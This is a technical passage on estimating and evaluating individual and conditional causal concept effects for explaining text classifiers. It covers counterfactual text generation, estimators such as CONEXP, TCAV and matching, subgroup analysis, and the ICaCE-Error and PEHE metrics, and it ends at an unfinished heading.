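Even perfect knowledge of the evening and the diner would leave some randomness in the individual effect as Abraham and colleagues define it, because the definition compares an average over possible texts with the one text that the diner really wrote. If *m<sub>u</sub>*(*a*) is the average output in situation *u* with the concept set to *a*, the definition splits into two parts:

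$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_u,\, c \to c') = \underbrace{m_u(c') - m_u(c)}_{\text{effect in this situation}} + \underbrace{m_u(c) - f(x_u)}_{\text{luck of the wording}}$$

If *c′* equals *c*, the first part is zero, but the second part usually isn't. Suppose the diner was equally likely to write any of three reviews after the same evening, with predicted ratings of 3.60, 3.78 and 4.20 stars, which average 3.86. If the diner wrote the middle one, "changing" the food from excellent to excellent has an effect of +0.08 stars. If the diner wrote the most favourable one, the effect is −0.34 stars.

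The wording term averages to zero over the texts that the diner might have written, so it does not affect the CaCE. But it adds a variance of 0.063 to the individual effects in this example, or a standard deviation of 0.25 stars, even if the concept has the same effect in every situation. Variation of about this size therefore does not show that a moderator exists.

Abraham and colleagues call this individual effect a theoretical quantity, and in practice they replace the average over possible texts with a single edited review. Two people editing the same review will rarely choose the same wording, so the edited text adds its own random variation to that of the original. If the two sources of variation are independent and equally large, the variance doubles to 0.126 and the standard deviation becomes 0.36 stars.

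Chance differences in wording don't affect the ICaCE of Toker and colleagues, because its fixed background terms also determine the wording. A change from *c* to *c* therefore always has an effect of zero. Their version is cleaner, but it can be used only when somebody controls how the texts are produced.

### When a language model writes the texts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a benchmark asks the model for a review with good food and then for the same review with bad food, the sampler makes new random choices the second time. Toker and colleagues warn that the result is often an entirely new story that shares little wording with the original, even when the prompts differ in only one concept. The difference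 between the classifier's outputs then combines the effect of the food with the effect of the other changes to the story.

The benchmark solves this by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of the sampler, to zero. The model then always writes the most probable token, so the text depends only on the prompt. However, each combination of concept values then produces only one text, and these texts are generic and repetitive, so the benchmark adds background material to the prompts to restore some variety. Deterministic decoding also does not guarantee that the two texts will be similar. One different word near the beginning can change everything after it, and all of those changes count as part of the concept's effect.

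One of the two alternatives that Toker and colleagues mention is to keep the randomness and average over several counterfactual texts. With the wording variance from the example above, a single random counterfactual gives an individual effect with a noise of 0.36 stars. Averaging over ten counterfactuals lowers this to 0.26, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.25, because the original review is still a single draw. Regenerating the original ten times as well reduces the noise to about 0.11 stars. But the result then describes the situation instead of the particular review that the classifier rated, which may not be what the person asking for an explanation wanted.

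The other alternative is to control the sampler. Both Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token *t* the program draws a random number *U<sub>t</sub>* from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, and then chooses

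$$\text{next token} = \underset{t}{\arg\max}\; \left(\log p_t + U_t\right)$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the model's probability for the token. Tokens chosen in this way have exactly the probabilities that the model assigned to them. But all the randomness now sits in the numbers *U<sub>t</sub>*, so a program can change something in the prompt and write the text again with the same numbers.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step, which adds almost no overhead, so that they can regenerate the same numbers later. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open language model, for a short story about a sea captain. The model named her Lyra and left her alone and full of regret at the end. They then changed the name to Maeve in the opening sentence and let the model write the rest again. With fresh random numbers, the story departed from the original after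 a few words. With the old numbers, it matched the original for one full sentence and the first few words of the next, but the name change led to a happy ending in which Maeve got her lost love back. They also changed one token in each of many answers to 2,000 questions. For both language models they tested, the regenerated text after that token was closer to the original with the old numbers than with fresh ones.

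Often nobody has saved the random numbers used to generate a text. Ravfogel and colleagues showed how to perform abduction for a language model by drawing random numbers that are consistent with an existing text. At each position, they draw the winning token's score, draw a lower score for every other token, and subtract the model's own scores to recover the random part. They used this method to study edits to a model's internals, including one meant to teach GPT2-XL, an older language model, that the Louvre is in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the model had placed the museum in Paris and computed what the edited model would have written. Only 54.6% of the new sentences moved the Louvre to Rome, and many changed other details. In one, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became a pope.

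#### The choice of sampler

The Gumbel-max trick favours the token the model originally chose. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and writes A. If a change to the prompt raises A to 0.7, the counterfactual token is certainly A. If the change lowers A to 0.5, the counterfactual token is still A five times out of six, whereas a fresh draw would give A only half the time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the observed token. Chatzi and colleagues see this as a desirable kind of stability, but they acknowledge Haugh and Singal's argument that its suitability depends on the application.

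Other samplers can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose that A and B each have a probability of 0.5 both before and after the prompt changes. The Gumbel-max trick then gives the same token both times. A contrived sampler could instead draw one number between 0 and 1 for both prompts, and write A for the lower half under the old prompt and for the upper half under the new one. It would also produce A half the time under each prompt, but it would switch the token every time. Nobody could distinguish these samplers by comparing texts from the two prompts, however many they collected. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice on grounds of convenience, citing its simplicity and its long use in research on human decisions. For a particular piece of software, the counterfactual can be determined, because the developer decides which sampler to use and can keep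 the random numbers.

The same issue arises when the model being explained samples its answers. Suppose a language model that screens job applications accepts each candidate with probability 0.5, whether or not the application mentions volunteering. If an analyst samples one answer for each version of an application, the two answers will disagree half the time, and the analyst may conclude that volunteering matters for half of the candidates. Comparing the probabilities instead of the sampled answers avoids this mistake.

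With saved random numbers, researchers can still find effects that a comparison of groups misses. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 generate 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the attributes that came after it. Most of the men kept the same income or earned less as women, and most of the women kept the same income or earned more as men. The median incomes of the original men and women were equal, which would have suggested that sex played no role. The finding about these individual changes depends on the Gumbel-max assumption.

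### What unpaired texts can show

Many analysts have no counterfactual texts, only a log of inputs with different concept values and the model's outputs. They can still estimate average and conditional effects under three conditions that Bi and colleagues state for treatments in general. For a concept, the first condition is that each logged output corresponds to the concept value in its text. The second is that, among inputs with the same measured features, the concept value is unrelated to anything else that affects the output. The third is that every combination of features occurs with each concept value. Choosing the concept value at random satisfies the second condition.

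Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 2,000 job applications mentions volunteering, and a screening classifier accepts half of the applications in each group. The average effect is zero, but the share of applications that the mention helps could be anything from 0 to 50%, as the following table shows.

| Accepted either way | Accepted only with volunteering | Accepted only without it | Rejected either way |
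|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In every row the classifier accepts 50% of the applications with volunteering (the first two columns together) and 50% of those without it (the first and third). The data are the same in all three rows, even though the classifier ignores volunteering in the top row and volunteering decides the outcome of every application in the bottom row.

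Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, work out the general case. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the acceptance rate with the concept and *p*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it, then

$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; \text{share helped} \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

and the share harmed is the share helped minus the average effect. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, volunteering helps between 20% and 60% of the applications and harms between 0% and 40%.

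A valid 95% prediction interval for an individual effect must contain the effect for at least 95% of the units. With a yes-or-no outcome, the effect is −1, 0 or +1. If both acceptance rates lie between 5% and 95%, the only interval that is sure to be valid runs from −1 to +1, which is uninformative because it includes every possible effect. This is true even for an infinitely large trial. The confidence interval for the average effect shrinks as the data grow, but the prediction interval for a single unit generally does not shrink to a point.

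The interval becomes informative when one outcome is rare. Suppose the classifier accepts 3% of the applications with volunteering and 1% of those without. Volunteering can then change the decision for at most 4% of the applications, so an interval containing only zero is valid at the 95% level. A large enough trial would still find a significant average effect of two percentage points. A reader could easily think these two results came from different classifiers.

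Numerical outputs have the same problem. Suppose the predicted star ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whether or not the review mentions noise. By Zhang and Richardson's argument, any valid 95% interval for the effect on one review has to reach from about −1.6 to +1.6 stars. Their simple construction, which subtracts the ends of two separate intervals, gives −2.2 to +2.2. Both intervals are consistent with the mention of noise having no effect on any review's predicted rating.

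#### Positive and negative contributions

*Beyond Conditional Average Effects* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) splits a conditional average into the contributions of positive and negative individual effects. The positive contribution is the average size of the positive effects multiplied by the share of units that have one, and the negative contribution is the same product for the negative effects. The conditional average is the positive contribution minus the negative one. In the example where "lively and loud" raised the ratings of 50 bar reviews by 0.30 stars and lowered those of 50 fine-dining reviews by 0.28, the contributions are 0.15 and 0.14. Their difference is the average effect of 0.01, and their sum is the mean absolute effect of 0.29.

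Calculating these contributions from unpaired data requires a further assumption, which Kawakami and Tian call monotonicity. Roughly, similar units must rank in the same order with the treatment as without it. Without this assumption, the data give only a lower and an upper bound. For the two identical distributions of star ratings above, the positive contribution can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.40 stars. It is 0 if every review keeps its rating, and 0.40 if the order reverses completely, so that the reviews with the highest predictions when noise is not mentioned have the lowest when it is.

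Monotonicity is reasonable if the unmeasured differences between reviews only shift the ratings up or down. It fails if an unmeasured feature reverses the concept's effect, as the type of venue did for "lively and loud", and the method is supposed to reveal such reversals. Measuring the type of venue and applying the method within each type would solve the problem in that example, but the analyst would already have to suspect that the venue mattered. Running the classifier on pairs of texts is a better check when pairs are available.

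### Should individual counterfactuals guide decisions?

Zhang and Richardson refer to a dispute about whether individual effects, and bounds on them, should help to choose a patient's treatment. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that they should. Dawid and Senn (2023) disagree in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They think a doctor should compare the expected outcomes of each treatment for similar patients, without considering what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

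Suppose that in a drug trial, 60 out of 100 patients recover with the drug and 40 out of 100 without it. The drug might help 20 patients and harm nobody, or it might help 60 and harm 40. If the doctor treats everyone, 60 patients recover in both cases, and no record of the results will ever show which case is true. A doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible should give the drug in either case, which supports Dawid and Senn.

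The answer changes if harming a patient counts for more than failing to help one. If each harm counts twice as much as each benefit, the drug scores +20 in the first population and 60 − 80 = −20 in the second. Further research could also achieve more in the second population, where a test that identified exactly who benefits would raise the number of recoveries from 60 to 100, while in the first it would leave the number at 60. Both are reasons to care about the bounds, though the first depends on a moral judgement that many doctors would not share.

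Mueller and Pearl also narrow the bounds by combining trials with records of what patients do when they choose for themselves. Suppose that half the patients recover in each arm of a trial, and that outside the trial half of all patients choose the drug, half decline it, and everybody recovers. The patients who would choose the drug must then all recover with it. They account for the full 50% who recover in the treatment arm, so the patients who would decline the drug do not recover with it. By the same reasoning, those who would decline it all recover without it, and those who would choose it do not. The drug therefore helps the half who would choose it and harms the other half, although the trial alone allowed each of these shares to be anywhere from 0 to 50%. In this example, however, a doctor could ask patients which treatment they would choose and look at the average effect within each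 group, so the individual counterfactuals add nothing to the decision.

Part of the dispute disappears when anyone can rerun the model. Given two versions of each application, an analyst can run the classifier on both and count how many applications the change helps or harms, instead of bounding the number. A company deciding whether to remove the applicant's gender from all applications can compare the classifier's decisions under both policies without knowing how any applicant's life would have differed had their gender been different.

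An applicant who wants to know whether she would have been accepted as a man is asking about an individual counterfactual, which an average for similar applicants cannot tell her. Dawid and Senn's objection concerns the choice of an action, so her question still has a point. Their doubts do apply to the text of her application, because her education and jobs might have been different if she had been a man, and no experiment can show what that man would have written. However, she can read the proposed application, whereas a patient's missing outcome cannot be seen. She can object, for example, that it changes her name but keeps her career break. When a person wrote the text, an explanation is therefore easier to check if it includes the edited version along with the effect.

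## Estimating effects for subgroups and for single inputs

When nobody has written the edited version of a review, an analyst needs an explanation method to predict how the edit would change the explained model's output. Some methods return the same number for every review, so they cannot show how the effect varies between reviews, no matter how much data they use. Others return a different number for each review, but the differences do not always reflect differences in the concept's effect. The table starts with the methods whose estimates vary least between reviews.

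| Method | What the answer can depend on | Concept changes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CONEXP | Only the concept change | All |
| S-Learner | The change and the input's other concept labels | All |
| TCAV, ConceptSHAP | The model's internal representation of the input | Does not distinguish between changes |
| INLP, LEACE, CausaLM | The model's internal representation of the input | Removal of the concept only |
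| Matching | The input's own output and the similar texts available | Those for which a similar text exists |
| Language-model rewriting | The whole text | All |

### Answers that depend only on labels

CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, is a baseline that Goyal and colleagues proposed. It takes the explained model's average output on texts where the concept has the new value and subtracts the average on texts where it has the old one:

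$$\mathrm{CONEXP}(c \to c') = \operatorname{mean}\{f(x) : C = c'\} - \operatorname{mean}\{f(x) : C = c\}$$

The formula does not depend on the review being explained, so the estimate is the same for every review. The estimate can also be wrong on average, because the same comparison earlier estimated the effect of service at 1.5 stars in a classifier that ignored service.

A linear explainer also gives one answer per change, but it takes the other concepts into account. In *MCCE*, a method for datasets where some concepts have no labels, Gao and Chen (2024) assume that a weighted sum of all the concepts reproduces the model's output exactly. Changing one concept then changes the output by its weight times the size of the change, whatever else the review contains. They argue that this assumption often holds approximately. When it does, the effect of a change hardly varies between reviews.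 It fails for the words "lively and loud", which raised the ratings of bars and lowered those of fine-dining restaurants. In such cases, a linear explainer can only give something close to the average effect.

The S-Learner comes from the statistics of treatment effects. An analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the treatment and the other measured features, then asks it for two predictions that differ only in the treatment. Abraham and colleagues use a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four concept labels. Suppose the output is the probability *p* that a review is favourable, and the regression contains only main effects, meaning one coefficient for each label and no products of labels:

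$$p = \sigma\left(a + b_{\text{food}} + b_{\text{ambiance}} + b_{\text{service}} + b_{\text{noise}}\right), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Each *b* is the coefficient for the review's label. Changing the food label from positive to negative replaces one coefficient with another, which shifts the sum by the same amount δ in every review. Since σ is increasing, the change in *p* always has the same sign as δ, so the predicted effect cannot be positive for one review and negative for another.

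The size of the effect does vary. If δ is −2, a review with a sum of 0 falls from a probability of 0.50 to 0.12, while one with a sum of 4 falls only from 0.98 to 0.88. These differences come from the shape of σ, and the regression would predict them even if it were fitted to data with no moderator.

With five star ratings the argument is weaker, because the probability of a middle rating can rise for one review and fall for another without any interaction. The predicted mean rating still moves in the same direction for every review if the change adds more to each rating's score than to the score of the rating below it.

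The restriction comes from the regression, since the S-Learner works with any model. Adding products for every pair of concepts would let the sign vary, but with three labels per concept this adds 24 terms for each class to the eight main effects. The products also would not help with "lively and loud", because the type of venue is not one of the four concepts.

Gao and Chen also use an S-Learner, but they subtract the classifier's actual output for the review instead of the regression's prediction for the unchanged labels. The two versions can give very different estimates for a single review. Suppose the regression predicts 3.9 stars for a review's labels and 2.1 stars when the food label is changed to bad. Abraham and colleagues' version gives −1.8 for every review with these labels. If the classifier actually returned 1.9 stars for one of them, Gao and Chen's version gives 2.1 − 1.9 =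 +0.2, so bad food appears to improve the rating.

Whether +0.2 is right depends on why the classifier's output was low. If the diner writes harshly about everything, they would have written harshly about the bad meal too, so the real effect is probably negative. If the output was low because of one unlucky phrase that the diner would not have repeated, an increase is correct under the definition of the individual effect. We cannot tell from the labels alone which case applies.

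### Directions inside the model

TCAV, which earlier gave colour the highest possible score in a classifier that ignored it, starts from a direction *v<sub>C</sub>* in the model's internal activations. It then takes a derivative at each input:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla f_k(\phi(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here φ(*x*) is the internal representation of the text and *f<sub>k</sub>* is the score of class *k*. The derivative measures how fast the score would rise if the representation moved slightly in the concept's direction. The usual TCAV score, the share of inputs where the derivative is positive, is a single number for the whole dataset.

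If the share of positive derivatives is 0.5, it can reveal opposite effects that would cancel in an average, but it can also result from tiny derivatives with random signs. A share of 0.9 can even go with a negative average, if the derivatives are slightly positive for 90 reviews and strongly negative for the other ten.

Abraham and colleagues use the derivative itself to estimate the effect for each review. The derivative varies with the input only if the part of the model above the representation is nonlinear. If a single linear layer turns the representation into class scores, the gradient is the same everywhere, so every review gets the same derivative.

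The derivative also doesn't distinguish between different changes to a concept. Abraham and colleagues train the direction to separate reviews that mention a concept, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. The derivative therefore gives the same estimate for a change from bad food to good food as for the reverse, although the two effects have opposite signs.

ConceptSHAP divides credit for the model's performance among the concepts. It measures how well the model performs with only some of the concept directions, adds one more concept, and records the improvement. The concept's score is a weighted average of these improvements over all possible sets of other concepts. In the original method, performance means accuracy on a test set, so each concept gets one score for the whole model. Abraham and colleagues replace accuracy with the class probabilities for a particular text. This gives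 a score for each input, but the score still reflects the concept's overall contribution and ignores the direction of the change. Toker and colleagues regard both TCAV and ConceptSHAP as mainly global methods and evaluate a combination of the two only globally.

### Removing a concept

Erasure methods delete the information about a concept from the model's representation of a text and compare the output before and after. The result can differ for every text, but the change is always from some value of the concept to no value.

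INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds, and after four or five the linear classifier did no better than chance. LEACE removes, in a single calculation, everything a linear classifier could use, and distorts the rest of the representation as little as possible. After either method, a nonlinear model may still recover the concept.

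CausaLM instead trains a new copy of the language model, with one extra objective that penalises it for representing the concept and another that preserves a correlated concept. It was designed to estimate an average effect. Abraham and colleagues skip the averaging to get an estimate for each review, but this estimate compares the outputs of two separately trained classifiers, so it also includes any difference between them that is unrelated to the concept.

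Erasure can estimate the effects of only two of the six directed changes to a restaurant concept, from positive to unknown and from negative to unknown. It may not apply at all in other datasets. Toker and colleagues use LEACE only for posts describing symptoms, because a symptom can be absent, whereas no concept value corresponds to a job candidate with no gender or no education.

The average effect of going from negative to positive equals the average effect of removing a negative mention minus that of removing a positive one. In the BERT classifier of Abraham and colleagues, removing a negative mention of food changes the prediction by 1.00 stars on average, and removing a positive one changes it by −0.82. The difference is 1.82 stars, close to the directly measured 1.90. This subtraction is impossible for a single review, because it would require removing praise for the food from a review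 that complains about it.

### Borrowing or writing another text

Matching searches a collection of real texts for one that resembles the review but has the new concept value, then subtracts the classifier's output for the review from its output for the match. Gat and colleagues give the example of changing the service to good in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", where the match might be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". The match has the right labels but describes a different restaurant and a different diner, so the difference between the two outputs mixes the effect of service with the effects of everything else that differs between the texts.

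The Approx baseline of Abraham and colleagues picks a match at random among reviews with the required labels. As the number of matches averaged grows, the estimate approaches the mean output for that combination of labels minus the output for the review itself. This is the S-Learner of Gao and Chen with every possible interaction between labels, so the predicted effect can change sign from one combination to another. Like their version, it wrongly counts anything unusual about the review as part of the effect.

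Four concepts with three values each have 81 combinations. Gat and colleagues searched about 730 reviews, an average of nine per combination, and found no exact match for some changes. When there is no exact match, Toker and colleagues allow one wrong label.

Other versions compare the texts themselves. A neural network turns each text into a vector, and the method chooses the candidate whose vector is closest in direction. This can account for a moderator that nobody labelled, such as the type of venue, if the network represents it. But if the network measures general similarity, the closest candidate may be a review of the same dish with the wrong value for service. Gat and colleagues therefore train a network specifically for matching. Training moves a review's vector towards those of rewritten versions with the desired change and of reviews that agree on the confounding concepts, and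 away from those of versions in which some other concept changed.

Gat and colleagues recommend averaging over several matches. If outputs vary by 0.5 stars among suitable matches, using one match adds 0.5 stars of noise to the estimate of an individual effect, and averaging ten matches reduces the noise to about 0.16. But each additional match is less similar to the review, so beyond some number the estimates get worse.

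Gat and colleagues create the missing text by asking a language model to change one concept in the review while keeping the confounding concepts fixed. They then run the explained model on the result. Because the explained model processes the whole new text, the estimated effect can depend on anything in the review, including features no one labeled. The method would find the opposite effects of "lively and loud" even if the venues were not labeled.

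The language model has to infer what else would have changed, and the prompt determines which effect it estimates. Toker and colleagues compare four prompts for job applications. The first names only the change, the second fixes all other concepts, the third fixes only the causes of the target concept, and the fourth also lists the concepts that the target influences, without fixing their values. The second prompt targets the direct effect and the fourth targets the total effect. If the change concerns gender, the fourth prompt therefore requires the language model to predict how much the candidate's education would have changed as a result.

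Rewriting is also slow, and some organisations cannot send their texts to an outside company. Gat and colleagues report that matching can be up to 1,000 times faster. The Causal Proxy Model of Wu and colleagues, which Gao and Chen test as a baseline, also needs less computation at the time of use. It adds a marker for the desired change to the end of the review and trains a copy of the explained model to predict the original model's output for the human-written edited version. Its estimate can also depend on the whole text, but it needs edited pairs for training and a newly trained copy for every model it explains.

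### From individual effects to conditional effects

Once an analyst has pairs of texts, whether people or programs wrote them, each pair yields a measured individual effect. The simplest way to look for moderators is to regress these effects on features of the inputs:

$$\widehat{\Delta}_i = \alpha + \beta V_i + e_i$$

If *V* is 1 for fine dining and 0 for bars, the "lively and loud" example gives α = 0.30, the effect for bars, and α + β = −0.28, the effect for fine dining. Editing noise ends up in *e<sub>i</sub>* and makes the estimates less precise, but does not bias them unless the edits are systematically different for one type of venue. Errors in *V* do bias the estimates. If 10% of the venue labels are wrong in each group, the two estimates move towards each other, to 0.24 and −0.22.

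The classifier's output for the original review is a misleading moderator for testing whether a concept matters more for favourable reviews, because that output is also part of the measured effect. Suppose a concept has no effect on any evening, the expected output varies between evenings with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, and chance differences in wording add variation with a standard deviation of 0.25 stars. Regressing the measured effects on the original outputs then gives a slope of −0.2, so the concept appears to lower the output for the most favourable reviews. Using the output for a second, independent rewording of the original as the moderator avoids this problem.

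When data has no pairs, statistical methods can estimate the missing outcomes. Bi and colleagues describe one, the X-learner, which predicts each unit's missing outcome from units that received the other treatment, takes the difference between the observed and predicted outcomes, and regresses these estimated effects on the measured features. With pairs of texts, running the explained model on both gives both outcomes, so only the regression is needed.

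#### Causal trees and forests

A regression needs a list of moderators in advance, whereas a tree searches for them. It tries every yes-or-no question about the inputs, splits the data by the question that best separates large effects from small ones, and repeats this within each part. On the 100 "lively and loud" reviews, it would split by type of venue rather than by day of the week or city, because only the type of venue separates the positive effects from the negative ones.

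As Bi and colleagues describe it, the causal tree of Athey and Imbens (2016) adapts this procedure to data without pairs. It splits the data to find groups that differ in treatment effect, rather than in outcome as an ordinary tree does. With pairs, an ordinary regression tree can find such groups if it is grown on the individual effects.

Trees can miss some interactions between features. If the words help bars at weekends and fine-dining restaurants on weekdays, and harm the rest, neither venue nor day separates the effects on its own, so a tree that considers one feature at a time may never make the first split. Adding a few reviews can also change a tree a great deal. Wager and Athey's causal forest (2018) averages many trees, and Bi and colleagues report that it allows confidence intervals for the conditional effect at a given combination of features. However, the analyst loses the short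 list of subgroups that a single tree provides.

### Subgroups fixed in advance and subgroups found in the data

If a company decides before looking at any results to compare the effect of noise in bars and in restaurants, the usual standard errors are valid. If it tries many subgroups and reports the one with the largest estimated effect, that estimate will tend to be too large. For example, if the true effect is the same in eight subgroups and each estimate has a standard error of 0.08 stars, the highest estimate will exceed the true effect by 0.11 stars on average.

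Athey and Imbens propose honest estimation, which uses one part of the data to choose the subgroups and a separate part to estimate the effect in each. Chance may still influence which subgroups are chosen, but it no longer inflates their estimated effects. With edited texts, an original review and all its edited versions have to go into the same part, since otherwise the two parts would share much of their wording. Abraham and colleagues follow this rule when they divide their reviews into training and test sets.

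Bi and colleagues point out that honest estimation does not correct for examining many subgroups. With eight independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value is 34%. They also warn that when effects vary little, flexible methods tend to report heterogeneity that does not exist, and methods that pull the estimates towards a common effect do better.

Showing that an effect reverses sign between subgroups requires more evidence than showing that it differs between them. Bi and colleagues cite Gail and Simon's distinction (1985) between quantitative interactions, where the effect changes in size, and qualitative ones, where it changes direction. Effects of 0.10 and 0.60 may clearly differ, but they are not evidence of a reversal because both are positive. To establish a reversal, an analyst has to show that the effect is above zero in one subgroup and below zero in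 another.

### How many pairs a subgroup needs

*CEBaB* contains 208 pairs that differ only in whether the review complains about the noise or does not mention it. Three yes-or-no moderators divide them into eight subgroups of 26 pairs at best. If the individual effects within a subgroup have a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, the standard error of the subgroup's average is

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.08$$

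and the 95% interval extends about 0.16 stars to either side. The average effect of this change on the BERT classifier is 0.44, so most subgroups would show a clear effect. Differences between subgroups are harder to detect. The standard error of the difference between two of them is 0.11, and an analyst would need a true difference of about 0.31 stars, or 70% of the average effect, to have an 80% chance of finding it.

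Dividing the pairs by the labels of the other three concepts would be worse, because the 27 combinations would leave fewer than eight pairs each and a standard error of 0.14. The same eight-way split of the 1,316 corresponding pairs for food would leave about 164 in each subgroup and a standard error of 0.03.

Purpose-built datasets can also have few pairs per subgroup. The dataset of nurse interviews in Toker and colleagues has 1,317 pairs, but its seven concepts allow 56 directed changes, which leaves about 24 pairs per change before any split into subgroups. A program can generate more pairs. With human edits, reducing the standard error to 0.03 in all eight noise subgroups would take about 1,420 pairs. At the 25 cents per edit that Abraham and colleagues paid, the editing would cost about $360, plus the labelling. Finding enough suitable reviews may be harder than paying for the edits,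 because few diners mention noise.

An analyst who can't collect more pairs can use the existing ones more efficiently by fitting a regression with three separate moderators. For each moderator, the regression compares 104 pairs with 104 others, which lowers the standard error of a difference to 0.06 if the moderators do not interact.

Another option is partial pooling, which Bi and colleagues recommend for small groups. It moves each subgroup's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the estimate is noisy. If the true subgroup effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the standard error is 0.08, each estimate keeps 61% of its distance from the average:

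$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.08^2} \approx 0.61$$

Pooling reduces the typical error, but it makes reversals harder to find. With an overall average of 0.40, a subgroup with a measured effect of −0.10 would get a pooled estimate of about +0.10. Anyone looking for reversals should report the original estimate and its standard error alongside the pooled one.

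## Scoring an explanation method input by input

An evaluator can test an explanation method on any pair of texts that differ in one concept. The method receives the original text and the concept change, and predicts how the explained model's output will change. The evaluator then runs the model on both texts and compares the change it observes, the reference effect, with the prediction. Abraham and colleagues average the distance between the two over all pairs and call the result the ICaCE-Error:

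$$\mathrm{ICaCE\text{-}Error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Dist}\left(\widehat{\Delta}_i,\; e_i\right), \qquad \widehat{\Delta}_i = f(x'_i) - f(x_i)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the original text, *x′<sub>i</sub>* is its edited version, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the method's prediction. The CaCE-Error averages first and compares afterwards, separately for each concept change:

$$\mathrm{CaCE\text{-}Error} = \left\lVert\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \widehat{\Delta}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \;\right\rVert$$

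The ICaCE-Error resembles an older measure from statistics, precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects (PEHE), which Jennifer Hill proposed in 2011. PEHE is usually the mean squared difference between true and predicted effects, or the square root of that mean, so a lower value is better despite the name. Researchers generally compute it on simulated data, since nobody observes a real patient's outcomes both with and without treatment. Because PEHE squares the errors, a single error of 0.8 counts as much as four errors of 0.4, whereas in the ICaCE-Error it counts only as much as two.

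The weights in the average can also change the score. Abraham and colleagues weight every pair of texts equally, while Gat and colleagues and Toker and colleagues average within each concept change first and then across the changes. Suppose a method has an error of 0.9 on the 1,316 *CEBaB* pairs in which food changes between negative and unknown, and 0.3 on the 208 pairs in which noise does. Its score is 0.82 if every pair counts equally and 0.60 if the two concept changes count equally.

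### The two parts of an individual error

Suppose the output is a single number, such as the mean predicted rating, and write *d<sub>i</sub>* = *e<sub>i</sub>* − Δ<sub>i</sub> for the error on input *i* and *d̄* for the average of these errors. Each error equals *d̄* plus its deviation from *d̄*. Squaring this sum gives a cross term, 2*d̄*(*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d̄*), which disappears in the average because the deviations add up to zero. What remains is

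$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\bar{d}^{\,2}}_{\text{squared error of the average}} +\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}_{\text{variance of the individual errors}}$$

The left side is the PEHE, and the first term on the right is the square of the CaCE-Error. A method with a CaCE-Error of zero can therefore still have a large PEHE, but a method with a large CaCE-Error always has a large PEHE. If the output has several entries, the equation holds for each entry and therefore also when summed over entries.

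The second term depends on how well the predictions follow the variation between inputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) + \mathrm{Var}(e) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e, \Delta)$$

If a method predicts the same effect for every input, as CONEXP does, the last two terms are zero and the variance of its errors equals the variance of the true effects. Predictions that vary across inputs have a lower error variance only if their covariance with the true effects is more than half their own variance. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4, and a method's predictions have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for a constant prediction, even though the predictions contain real information about which inputs respond more strongly. Reducing the standard deviation of the predictions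 to 0.12, the best value at this correlation, would lower the standard deviation of the errors to 0.38.

### When the two scores disagree

In the following invented example, a concept change raises the output for two inputs and lowers it for two others. Method A predicts no effect for any input. Method B correctly predicts how the effects differ between inputs, but each prediction is 0.2 too high. Method C predicts effects of the right size, but their signs are unrelated to the true ones.

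| | True effect | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Input 2 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Input 3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Input 4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| CaCE-Error | | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ICaCE-Error | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| PEHE | | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Method A has a CaCE-Error of zero, but Method B is closer to the true effect for every input and gets every sign right. Method A is therefore the better choice for estimating how the average output would shift if the concept changed everywhere, and Method B for explaining a single prediction.

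In this decomposition, all of Method B's squared error, 0.04, comes from getting the average wrong. An evaluator who knew the true average could remove that error by subtracting 0.2 from each prediction, without learning anything more about the inputs. Method A's squared error, 0.16, is all variance, and correcting it requires knowing which inputs respond in which direction.

Method A has an error of 0.4 on every input, while Method C's errors are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The two methods have the same ICaCE-Error, but Method C has twice the PEHE. PEHE therefore scores Method C, which is sometimes exactly right and sometimes badly wrong, as worse than Method A, which is always moderately wrong.

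### What each distance ignores

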